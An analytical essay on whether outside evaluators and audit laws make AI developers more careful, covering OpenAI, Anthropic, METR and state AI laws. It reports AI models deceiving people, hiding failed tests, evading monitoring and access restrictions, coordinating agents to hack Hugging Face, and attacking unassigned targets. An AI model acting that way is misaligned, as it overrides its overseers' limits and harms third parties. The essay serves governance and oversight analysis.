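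Outside audits also carry security risks. A detailed account of how a model escaped a company's monitoring could help an attacker do the same, and every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person a thief could target. OpenAI can therefore withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security as well as intellectual property. Even an assessor unsympathetic to the company would want some of this information kept out of a public report.

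The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer rewards its model in an unusual way during training, which makes the model better at programming but also teaches it to hide failed tests. Both competitors and people trying to judge the model's safety would want to know about the reward. The developer and the evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether to publish it. A neutral third party could settle such disputes, but at present the developer usually has the stronger position because it controls the evaluator's access.

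Evaluators need secrecy too, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a technical arrangement that prevents Google from seeing the evaluator's prompts. They expect it to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The arrangement works for a fixed set of questions, but is less useful to an evaluator who needs to interview engineers or read training records.

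OpenAI also says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right about the standards, since the White House accord called for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work, and Anthropic also says that the rules for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. A cautious pilot is a sensible way to learn what goes wrong. But there were no standards in September either, when Altman made a much broader promise, so their absence better explains why the four agreements differ from one another than why they all fall short of what he said.

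### Three dismissals

That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the three were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration.

The three have described a different problem. They say OpenAI was retreating from its promise to evaluators. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at the company he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak has called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

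Both accounts could be true, since the employees could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the promise. Without knowing what they shared, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for helping evaluators too much. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees. An engineer who is unsure what counts as improper sharing has good reason to say nothing, especially if the last person to work closely with evaluators lost his job.

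OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling its staff in writing what they can discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish them for it. The company could still act against someone who gave trade secrets to a competitor.

### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Reforms like those in Gujarat could make AI evaluators less dependent on developers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each developer an evaluator and pay the evaluator a fixed fee from the fund. Assignments would probably have to last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for audits in which the auditor needs time to learn about the client, as an accountant does with a company's books.

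Re-checks might be easier for AI models than for factories in Gujarat in one respect. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests on the same system. The two evaluators could still disagree about what the results mean, since AI has no equivalent of a legal limit for smoke. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky without a better way to settle such disagreements, because they might just be paid for agreeing with the re-checker. Each re-check would also let more outsiders see the developer's secrets.

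Random assignment would be harder, because there are few evaluators and they specialise. An organisation that tests for biological risks cannot easily replace one that studies deception. The assigning body could still choose an evaluator on its merits, as long as the developer could not reject one for being too strict.

Some proposals for regulating AI would have governments license the organisations that check developers, but each developer would still choose and pay its own checker. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives the checkers a financial reason to be lenient, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose its own money, so it would want an accurate assessment even if the developer did not. However, it would care only about the harms that its policy covered.

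## What AI developers did after outside evaluators reported

Since 2025, outside evaluators have reported serious faults in several AI models and in developers' own risk assessments. In most cases the developer took a cautious step around the same time, such as repairing a model, pausing training or moving staff to safety work. The evaluator deserves credit for that step only if the developer would not have taken it otherwise.

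Publication dates are a poor guide to whether a report influenced a developer's decision. A developer with the right to redact a report reads it before the public does, so it can act on the findings before they appear. It may also have found the fault on its own, in which case a later report will seem to have prompted a decision the company had already made.

### Advice before a release

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Apollo found that the snapshot readily deceived people, and therefore advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to customers or inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) when it released the finished model that May. It said it had seen similar problems in its own tests and had since largely fixed them.

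Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in the sense that it never released that snapshot. But developers make many snapshots while training a model and do not intend to release most of them. Anthropic's staff had noticed the same problem, so they would probably have worked on it anyway. Apollo may have made them take it more seriously, but no public evidence shows whether its advice delayed the model's release.

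There is better evidence that outsiders had an effect in the case of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method for testing how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it to do harm. OpenAI says their recommendations led it to change the final procedure. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

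OpenAI probably would not have made exactly those changes on its own. The changes improved its test, but that is different from making the company more willing to delay a release. OpenAI also says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it gives no example of a release it postponed because of one.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had already paused use of a model without outside advice before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions on what it could reach, which OpenAI had not predicted from its tests. The company suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor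 that could interrupt it.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account.

On the same day, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the July 11–13 attack on Hugging Face, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The agents had been taking a security test, so the new safeguards may not have covered them. Even so, OpenAI had missed a much larger failure than the ones it had noticed and learned well from.

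METR and Redwood Research published their findings on August 26. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt described how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The investigation took place after the harm, so it could not influence the decision whether to run the test.

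The outside report also came too late to explain OpenAI's first pause. On August 18 the company said it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. Axios noted in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that OpenAI had already slowed its most advanced work when the report appeared. The investigators could have influenced the pause by what they told OpenAI privately, but the attack alone was enough reason to pause.

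According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI started the largest run on August 28, two days after the report came out. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. If publication had made the company more cautious, it would probably have waited longer. But it may already have finished the safeguards it wanted or taken the findings into account.

The next pause came after an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. OpenAI stopped that run and later said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Neither account attributes the pause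 to an outside evaluator.

The report may have influenced other people more than it changed OpenAI's training schedule. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face hack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings attracted lawmakers' attention. On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators more access, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Some of this would have happened without METR and Redwood, because OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed the attack, but the investigators told the public much more about the agents' behaviour.

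OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about five weeks after the report. Korbak, the company's contact for the investigators, says OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI disputed this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

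If Korbak is right about why he lost his job, the investigation made OpenAI less open to future investigations. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to distance itself from METR. OpenAI did not do so completely, since it included METR among the assessors it announced in November.

### Astra and the model that followed it

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published these results on September 28, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing the model 25 days earlier.

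The first customers therefore had to decide whether to use Astra without seeing the results. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, since the institute ran the tests before the release. If it did, it still released the model, but with restrictions. It had classed Astra on September 1 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and had limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had warned in early August that Astra might reach that level, so it probably would have restricted the model even without the British tests.

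Also on September 28, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The British institute had found a similar fault in the previous version, but the dates alone do not show that its report stopped the release.

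OpenAI's staff more likely found the fault themselves, perhaps while looking harder after the September 20 incident. The institute could have helped by showing OpenAI what to look for, but there is no public evidence that it did. Either way, shelving GPT-6.1 was a bigger sacrifice than any developer is known to have made because of an outside evaluator's report.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has received more published criticism from METR than any other developer, largely because it has asked for more. METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared that October, after both models were on sale. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. These reviews could improve Anthropic's account of the risk, but they came too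 late to affect the original decisions to release the models.

In a harsher review in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR also said the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself.

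In its next report, in August, Anthropic did estimate how much its progress had accelerated, and concluded that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. This may have been a response to METR, although Anthropic also had its own reason to measure acceleration, because its safety policy contained a threshold for it. METR then spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

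METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the outside report that NPR mentioned in November. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

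The finding mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling, defined as a year in which the company makes as much progress as it normally would in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. METR's estimate was almost exactly at that threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reported METR's view that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

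Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes other events from the same weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-August to late October | METR examined Anthropic's internal data |
| October 26 | Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay training a new model by more than a month |
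| November 2 | Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR published its assessment |
| November 9 | Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 |
| November 10 | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares began trading |
| November 30 | Amodei announced the training delay and further safety measures |

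An outside evaluator's influence fits the timing better in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's. Anthropic had to read METR's assessment before November 5 to redact it, so it may well have known the findings when it warned investors on November 2. In August, Anthropic had concluded that it had not reached the threshold, and it reversed that conclusion five days after METR published.

But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, so its lawyers had reason to disclose the threshold whatever METR thought. The company's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising too. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that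 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy.

Anthropic also said it based its new conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had mainly measured progress up to October, so the two reached similar conclusions for partly different reasons. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its conclusion.

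METR may therefore have brought the announcement forward, or made it harder for Anthropic to avoid. That would be an achievement for an evaluator without any authority, but admitting to a risk does not by itself reduce it. Anthropic released two new models between METR's report and the announcement. It did not think Mythos 5.2 itself met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

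### The delay and the missing pledge

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving several dozen earlier, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company would also wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

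Anthropic disclosed the delay ten days before METR published its report, so the publication cannot have caused it. METR was still working inside the company, or had only just finished, when Anthropic made the decision, so its questions could have played a part. But Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, whereas METR had been studying the speed of research. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company also wanted to improve the model's alignment.

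The blog Tech Trenches doubts whether outsiders can know that there was a delay. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to continue. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news, though index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

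Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. It dropped its original safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). METR had already begun reviewing the company's risk reports, but this did not prevent the change.

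While an outsider was reviewing its work, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause. It later delayed a model even though it had made no such promise. The presence or absence of an evaluator does not easily explain these two decisions. Competition better explains the first. The second probably had several causes, including the growing power of the models and incidents across the industry that summer.

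### Signs of harm

In the earlier illustration, a developer became less careful when an auditor's clean report protected it from blame. There are some signs that developers use evaluators this way. OpenAI summarizes outside tests in the documents it publishes with new models, and has said that these tests help validate its safety claims and build trust. A customer who reads that outsiders tested a model may not notice how little time the testers had.

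Even critical reports can reassure people. McCandlish said METR's findings about Anthropic were "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He has a point, because a company that wanted to hide its acceleration would not have invited METR. But he was also presenting a critical report as evidence of openness two weeks before the shares began trading. If investors reacted as he hoped, the report hurt Anthropic less than its contents would suggest.

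In an August 2026 statement, Meta blamed its testing partner, the security firm Irregular. Vale similarly tried to blame the company that had certified its dam, but Irregular's job was to test models, not to vouch for their safety. A tester that sets up an exercise badly may deserve some of the blame. Meta made the statement after the event, so it is not evidence that Meta had been less careful because it expected to have someone to blame.

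Testing can cause accidents as well as find faults. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Halting the evaluations reduced the chance of another break-in, but also prevented them from finding faults in newer models during that time.

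The most worrying sign is how much companies use powerful AI before releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People's estimates of their own productivity are often wrong, but these show how heavily staff relied on an unreleased model.

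An evaluator who tests only models that are about to go on sale will miss companies' internal use of their models and may misread a postponed release. If a company delays a model's release while its researchers keep using it, the delay reduces the danger of misuse by outsiders but not the danger that the model will escape control inside the company. The reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its public release, so they don't show how much the company still used it.

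But this is weak evidence of displacement, because AI developers, unlike the party workers in Ghana, have strong commercial reasons to use their best models internally whether or not anyone tests the public ones. They have also started to let evaluators examine this internal use. According to thezvi, OpenAI's November assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR noticed Anthropic's acceleration partly because it could see the unreleased models.

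No public case shows a developer running fewer of its own tests because it expected outside evaluators to find the faults. But such a case would be hard to detect, because a manager who cancels tests is unlikely to announce it and evaluators seldom study managers' decisions.

### Why the cases do not settle the question

These cases involve only a few developers. METR's *Featured Research* lists six reports produced with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, and four are about Anthropic alone. If Anthropic became more careful over that period, its reviewers might have caused the improvement, but so might its managers, its staff or its preparations to sell shares, and there is no similar company without reviewers to compare it with.

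The selection problem applies here too, because Anthropic invited its reviewers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this is how Altman came to match Anthropic's promise about evaluators, competition for staff could explain both why OpenAI brought in evaluators and any extra care that followed.

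Meanwhile, the models have become more capable, which makes it difficult to tell whether a developer is taking more or less risk. Suppose a developer tests one model for 20 days and its successor for 30. If the successor is so much more capable that it needs 40 days of testing to reach the same level of safety, the developer is taking more risk than before, despite the longer testing. Pauses are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI paused more often in 2026 than in earlier years, partly because its agents had become able to break into other companies' systems.

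Developers also made each decision under several pressures. When OpenAI paused training in September, it was dealing with a new failure, the consequences of the summer's attacks, and public calls for the whole industry to slow down. An evaluator's report was one more pressure, and even OpenAI's managers might not know which one was decisive.

With so few cases, a moderate effect in either direction would be almost impossible to detect, so the lack of a proven effect does not show that evaluators have none. Evaluators have found faults that developers missed or understated, and developers have sometimes changed a test or a public statement as a result. But none of the cases so far is a clear example of a developer postponing a release because an outside evaluator reported a fault.

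Later cases would be easier to judge if developers promised in advance which results would delay a release and gave the evaluator the planned release date and the list of internal tests before it began work. The evaluator could then compare the plan with what the developer did after receiving the findings. Transluce may get some of this information in early 2027, because OpenAI intends the second assessment to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

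## Laws that attach a penalty or a shield to an AI audit

AI developers invited most of the evaluators who criticised them in 2025 and 2026, and a critical report carried no automatic penalty. Laws passed or proposed in 2026 could change this. In the terms of the earlier illustration, a law can raise the report cost by letting an official act on an adverse report, or create a shield by protecting a developer that has a clean one, but several laws do neither.

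| Measure | Effect on an audit report | Who receives the report | Who can act on it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Makes an adverse one costlier | The public, a state agency and the Attorney General, all with redactions | Attorney General | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would make an adverse one costlier | Federal overseers | US Attorney General, in an earlier draft | Not yet law |
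| EU AI Act | Can make an adverse one costlier, but requires no outside audit | The European Commission, if it asks | The Commission | August 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Protects a company with a clean one | The company, which can use it in court | Courts | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Lets a court decide what it is worth | The company | Courts | January 1, 2027, with rules for verifiers due a year later |
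| California AB 1405 | Neither; it regulates auditors | The company | A state agency and the Attorney General, against the auditor | January 1, 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Neither; it requires no audit | Nobody | Nobody | January 1, 2027 |
| White House accord | Neither; it is voluntary | Not specified | Nobody, in law | September 29, 2026 |

### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Senate Bill 315 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over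 $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the company has complied.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report describes any important departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

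Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The Attorney General still has to prove the violation, but can use the auditor's list of departures from the framework to decide where to look.

These fines are small for companies of this size. In the illustration, adding $3 million to the report cost raises the highest cost of care a developer will accept by $0.6 million if the auditor catches haste 20 per cent of the time, and by $1.8 million if it does so 60 per cent of the time. Twenty violations could cost up to $58 million if a court counted each one separately, but nobody yet knows how courts will count them.

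Publication probably matters more than the fines. Customers, investors and lawyers for people harmed by the model can all read the report. The Act doesn't let private citizens sue over a breach, but it doesn't affect their other legal rights, so an injured person could try to use the auditor's findings in an ordinary negligence case. The Act also gives the developer no protection in return for a clean report.

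The Act does not entitle the Attorney General to the unredacted report, even on request. Developers may redact only for reasons such as trade secrets or security, and must explain what kind of information they removed and why. Still, a developer could remove the evidence for a finding, as OpenAI can under its agreement with Apollo Research.

A larger weakness is that developers write the frameworks themselves. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no limit on acceptable risk. Under the Illinois law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause development if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor could then have found it fully compliant. Fines for broken promises also give developers a reason to promise less.

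The yearly audit is also not tied to release dates, so it may come months after a risky launch. But a developer could not avoid the auditor just by keeping a dangerous model inside the company, because the framework has to address models used only internally. The developer must also regularly send the state agency summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, but it cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. It is unclear whether a joint business like Anthropic's with Accenture would count. The answer could matter a great deal because Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Ordinary auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit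 experience or the required independence.

Employees who work on serious safety incidents are protected from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to auditors. An engineer who told an auditor that a test had been rushed would have to rely on some other law for protection.

### Regulators with stronger powers

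Members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations", private auditors that would report to federal overseers.

The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the auditors, review their findings and refer violations to the US Attorney General or another agency. Developers would have to use an auditor twice a year, show it unredacted records and let it talk to staff.

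Under the draft, auditors would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, so a developer could not pass by promising very little. This would fix the main weakness of the Illinois law. But the Center's own reports would only summarise findings across the industry, so unless the auditors' individual reports were also public, customers and staff might learn less about a particular company than they would in Illinois.

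Illinois also lets developers follow a federal law instead of its own audit requirement, if the state agency has designated that law as equivalent or stricter.

The European Union does not require independent audits of general-purpose AI models, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against their providers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

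An evaluator's report in a company's files could therefore become evidence for a regulator that can stop sales. This gives a developer that already has an adverse report a reason to fix the fault quickly, as a Safety Board recommendation does for an aircraft manufacturer. But a developer that expects an adverse report has a reason not to invite the evaluator, since the law does not require it to. The regulator's powers are too new for anyone to know which effect is larger.

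Dario Amodei wants American law to go further. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, he proposed mandatory outside tests for the most powerful models, with the government able to block or reverse the release of any that failed. The evaluators still could not stop a release themselves, but their findings could lead directly to the government stopping it.

### How California's shield disappeared

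The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 let developers volunteer to have a private body certify their models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said developers that did so would be eligible for "certain legal protections".

Legislators weakened those protections in stages. Under the March 2025 version, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that the model had been certified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) called this civil immunity. By May, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). An injured person could overcome this presumption with evidence. It may have protected developers less than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

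Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, without either of the protections that made up its shield. AI Frontiers had reported in July that the bill had failed. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

A court can decide how much weight, if any, to give a clean report. The audit could also help the injured person, for instance if the auditor had warned the developer about the fault that caused the harm. Developers won't know how much protection a clean report gives them until California's courts rule.

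The rest of SB 813 is voluntary. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set out who can become an independent verification organization, but no developer has to hire one. These organizations will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and funding, not on what they found at any particular company.

An earlier draft would have created a commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and asks the agency only to identify existing standards. The courtroom provision covers only audits that follow a standard identified under the law, so which audits it covers depends on which standards the agency identifies.

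A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register from 2029. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the Attorney General. These rules could improve detection by making a careless audit riskier for the auditor. However, the auditor gives its report to the company, and the summary mentions no duty to publish it.

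AB 1405 also became somewhat weaker as it was revised. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final summary mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor hoping for a job could be lenient and then apply once the audit ended.

### Connecticut, New York and the White House

Connecticut has kept the kind of shield that California dropped. AI Frontiers describes a pilot lasting several years, in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organizations. Their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. This might make companies careless if a certificate is usually enough to win the case, but probably not if it only slightly strengthens their defence.

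New York State's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework from January 1, 2027, but doesn't require an audit. Latham & Watkins notes that developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, as a California law already requires. The California law also requires developers to follow their frameworks, so a developer that promised outside testing in its framework and then skipped it could be fined up to $1 million. A developer could avoid that risk by not promising outside testing.

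The White House accord of September 29, 2026 covers more of the leading developers by name than any of these laws, but nobody can enforce it. A company that broke its promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator would risk only its reputation. That risk may deter companies somewhat, because six of them made the promise together in public, and each has a reason to point out when a rival breaks it.

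### New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent audit of certain automated tools they use to screen job applicants. The audit must test the tools for racial and sex bias, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

Researchers who searched employers' websites in 2024 found few published audits. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in an employment decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the company ignored the law or was exempt from it.

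The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement and found it ineffective. The city relied largely on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't hear back seldom knows that software was involved, let alone that nobody had audited it.

Illinois should find missing audits more easily. Its law applies to a handful of large companies, identified by their revenue and computing power. From 2027, these companies must file disclosure statements with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed.

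But New York City's experience suggests that an employer whose audit would reveal bias may prefer a small fine for having no audit to the lawsuits that a published one could bring. Illinois has the same problem. An AI developer that expected an adverse report to cost it $50 million could save money by refusing the audit and paying the $1 million fine. A famous company would probably suffer almost as much from the refusal as from the report, but a less prominent one might not. The fine for having no audit should therefore be larger than the likely cost of a bad audit.

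We can learn little from the New York City law about whether audits make anyone more careful. To find out, researchers would need to compare the bias in employers' tools before and after an audit, including at employers that published nothing.

### Does a shield attract careful developers or careless ones?

Supporters of liability protection argue that it gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the 2025 version of the bill for encouraging cooperation without heavy-handed regulation, though it urged caution about who would certify the companies.

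AI Frontiers argues against giving certified companies legal protection. If companies choose and pay their certifiers, a company that wants protection will look for a lenient one, as securities issuers shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Either side could be right, depending on how good the auditors are.

The table applies the earlier example to both arguments. It shows, in millions of dollars, the highest cost of care that a developer will accept if an adverse report costs it $50 million and a shield halves its loss from an accident. The figures exclude the auditor's fee.

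| Arrangement | Auditor catches 20% of haste | Auditor catches 60% of haste |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit, no shield | 80 | 80 |
| Voluntary audit with a shield | 60 | 90 |
| Compulsory audit with a shield | 60 | 100 |
| Compulsory audit, no shield | 90 | 110 |

Without a shield, no developer volunteers for an audit, because an audit brings only the risk of an adverse report. The threshold stays at 80, the same as with no auditor.

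If the auditor is good, a shield attracts only careful developers. A careful developer has an expected accident loss of 20, so a shield that removes half of it is worth 10. A hasty developer would save 20 on average from the shield but lose 30 from adverse reports, so it does not seek it. Developers for which care costs between 80 and 90 now take care so that they qualify, as supporters of the shield hope.

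If the auditor is weak, the shield is worth more to hasty developers than to careful ones. A hasty developer saves 40 on average and loses only 10, so it gains 30, three times as much as a careful developer. The certificate then attracts the companies that least deserve it. The same happens if both a good and a weak auditor are available, because hasty developers will choose the weak one and the threshold falls back to 60.

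Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a lenient auditor's licence. AI Frontiers doubts that this would work, because a government able to spot a lenient AI audit would already have much of the expertise it is hiring auditors to provide. In Gujarat, false reports were common even though the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, which supports this doubt.

Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that has certified the safety of electrical goods for more than a century. AI Frontiers answers that the company began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when certified goods burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but a dangerous toaster would usually hurt the people who bought it, so buyers want the certificate to be reliable. A company that buys an AI model has less reason to care whether the model could help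 someone attack a stranger.

A shield can make developers less careful even if the auditor catches every breach of its standard. AI Frontiers argues that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns protection. Suppose a certified developer discovers a danger that the standard does not mention. Fixing it would cost $5 million and prevent $8 million in expected accident losses, so a developer without a shield would fix it. If the certificate shields the developer from half of those losses, the fix saves it only $4 million, so the developer leaves the danger in place. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the shield to harms the auditor tested for.

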